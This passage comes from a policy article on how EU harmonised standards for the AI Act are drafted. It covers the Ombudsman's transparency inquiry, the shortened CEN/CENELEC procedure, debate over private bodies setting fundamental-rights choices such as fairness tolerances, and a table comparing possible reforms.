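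The Observatory had asked for the minutes and the experts' affiliations under EU access rules, and the Commission replied that it did not receive the minutes directly or hold documents showing the affiliations. Yet it told the Ombudsman that five officials in its AI Office have access to the committee's online folders. According to the Commission, those folders show which national body appointed each expert but not whom the expert works for. The Observatory did not use its right to ask for a review of the refusal, so nobody tested whether having access to a document counts as holding it under the rules.

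In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission again, in a letter titled *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the 2024 judgment concerned finished standards and did not settle whether the public interest might also require disclosing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Anjinho found no maladministration on 25 November 2026. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their standards was meaningful. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency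 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Observatory therefore lost on its claim that the Commission had behaved improperly, but got some support on secrecy. The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions. If it ignores them, someone could still request the minutes and challenge a refusal in court.

### The faster procedure

The standards bodies shortened their procedure soon after the inquiry began. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The full working groups would then receive those drafts for information and final comments. The same decision allowed drafts that pass the enquiry stage to skip the Formal Vote, with comments left for the next version.

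Suppose an equality body objects during the enquiry to a clause that lets providers set their own tolerances. Under the usual procedure, the working group would consider the objection before the Formal Vote, and national bodies that disagreed with its response could vote against the text. Under the faster procedure, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard with the clause unchanged. Once the Commission cites the standard, providers that follow it gain the presumption of conformity, while the objection is deferred to a later edition.

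The equality body's best chance is to persuade enough national bodies to reject the whole draft at the enquiry, but delegations that object to only one clause may be reluctant to do so. Limiting the drafting group to active experts may also favour organisations that can afford to be active, although CEN and CENELEC consulted the four publicly funded organisations about the decision.

Delay also has drawbacks, because providers working without a standard face even less outside scrutiny than a committee does. CEN and CENELEC also kept the public enquiry. But they were aiming for the end of 2026, and the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties gives them more time to restore the Formal Vote for the remaining drafts.

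### Should private bodies define fundamental rights?

Some critics think standards bodies should not be making these decisions at all, so better attendance and open minutes would not satisfy them. EU product law is supposed to separate political questions from technical ones. Legislators decide how much protection people get, and standards bodies work out how to provide it. In Galvagna's example, a law on boats sets maximum noise levels in decibels, so the engineers who write the standard do not have to decide how much noise is too much.

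The AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and somebody has to decide what is appropriate. If the standards committee decides, a private body makes a political choice about people's rights. Often the committee leaves the decision to the provider, so a private company makes that choice.

Lawyers connect this problem to the *Meroni* case of 1958, in which the Court of Justice held that European institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not wide discretion. Gornet cites legal scholars who consider the delegation to the standards bodies excessive under that test. Others doubt that engineers know enough human rights law to judge when an interference with a right is justified. Anjinho accepted part of the premise in her opening letter, writing that CEN and CENELEC would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

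The Commission's main reply is that it checks every standard before citing it. For the AI standards, it has chosen to use its own staff rather than appoint outside consultants. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission's reviews can lead it to reject a standard, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001.

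However, the Commission also maintains that it is not allowed to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements. The critics dispute whether a tolerance for unequal error rates is technical content.

Under the review checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should also avoid interpreting legal requirements, but it is hard to do both. A committee that sets a limit of five percentage points has arguably interpreted the Act's phrase "appropriate measures". It can avoid interpreting the phrase by telling providers to set and justify their own limit, but that leaves them a great deal of choice.

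The European Parliament, the EU's only directly elected institution, can formally object to a standard only after its citation. National governments can also object at that stage, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Defenders also point out that harmonised standards are voluntary, so a provider may prove its compliance in another way. Gornet argues, however, that the legal advantages of following the standards often make them compulsory in practice. More fundamentally, only the provider has this choice. A job applicant cannot ask the retailer to assess her with software built to a different standard.

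Courts offer some protection. In *James Elliott Construction*, which produced the 2016 ruling on monitoring, the Court of Justice confirmed that it could interpret a harmonised standard. But a court acts only when somebody brings a case, and a rejected applicant may not know that a standard affected the decision.

Expertise justifies giving engineers a large part in designing the tests. Someone who has never tested a machine-learning system will probably write a bad test for one, and the companies that have to use a standard know a lot about whether it is workable. But that expertise gives them no special authority over how many suitable applicants from one group an employer may wrongly reject, a question the applicants understand well themselves.

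The Act leaves political choices to private bodies, as its critics say. The Commission's review of those bodies' standards is substantial, so the critics are less convincing when they suggest that nobody supervises them. The review's weakness is that it tests standards against a law that is vague on the points in dispute.

### Which remedy for which problem?

People who agree that the system needs reform often have different faults in mind, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

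| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fund more civil society experts and recognise more kinds of organisation | Lack of money and missing interests | Private bodies would still decide |
| Create a central hub to help newcomers | Complexity and inexperience | Large companies would still have bigger teams |
| Publish affiliations and minutes | Outsiders cannot see who shaped a clause | Seeing a choice gives no power to change it |
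| Give free access to cited standards | The paywall | Access would come after the choices |
| Restore the Formal Vote for every draft | Objections that wait for the next version | National bodies would still cast the votes |
| Have the Commission write "common specifications" | Delegation to private bodies | Officials, not elected members, would decide |
| Set up a public benchmarking institute | Questions that the committee avoids | Someone would still have to set the limits |
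| Put limits in the law itself | Political choices made outside the legislature | Laws are slow to change, and one limit may not suit every use |

Publishing affiliations is probably the easiest first step, because it takes little work and excludes no one. It would also settle the argument between the Observatory and the Commission about who dominates the committee. Publishing minutes is harder, because experts may speak less freely if their employers' competitors can read what they said. The committee could instead publish the main options it considered for each disputed clause and its reasons for choosing one, without attributing remarks to individuals.

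More funding would help most with the problem Gornet's interviewees described. But Galvagna thinks it is unlikely to be enough, because adding campaigners to a committee of engineers does not give it the authority to interpret fundamental rights. She therefore suggests common specifications, technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself where standards are missing or inadequate. They would at least come from a public institution. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write any, but it left the option open in case it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

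For the few choices that matter most, legislators could write the limit into the law, as they did for boat noise. A limit for recruitment software would require them to choose between fairness metrics, which they may prefer to avoid. But members of the European Parliament would have to debate the choice in public, and voters could find out how their representatives voted.
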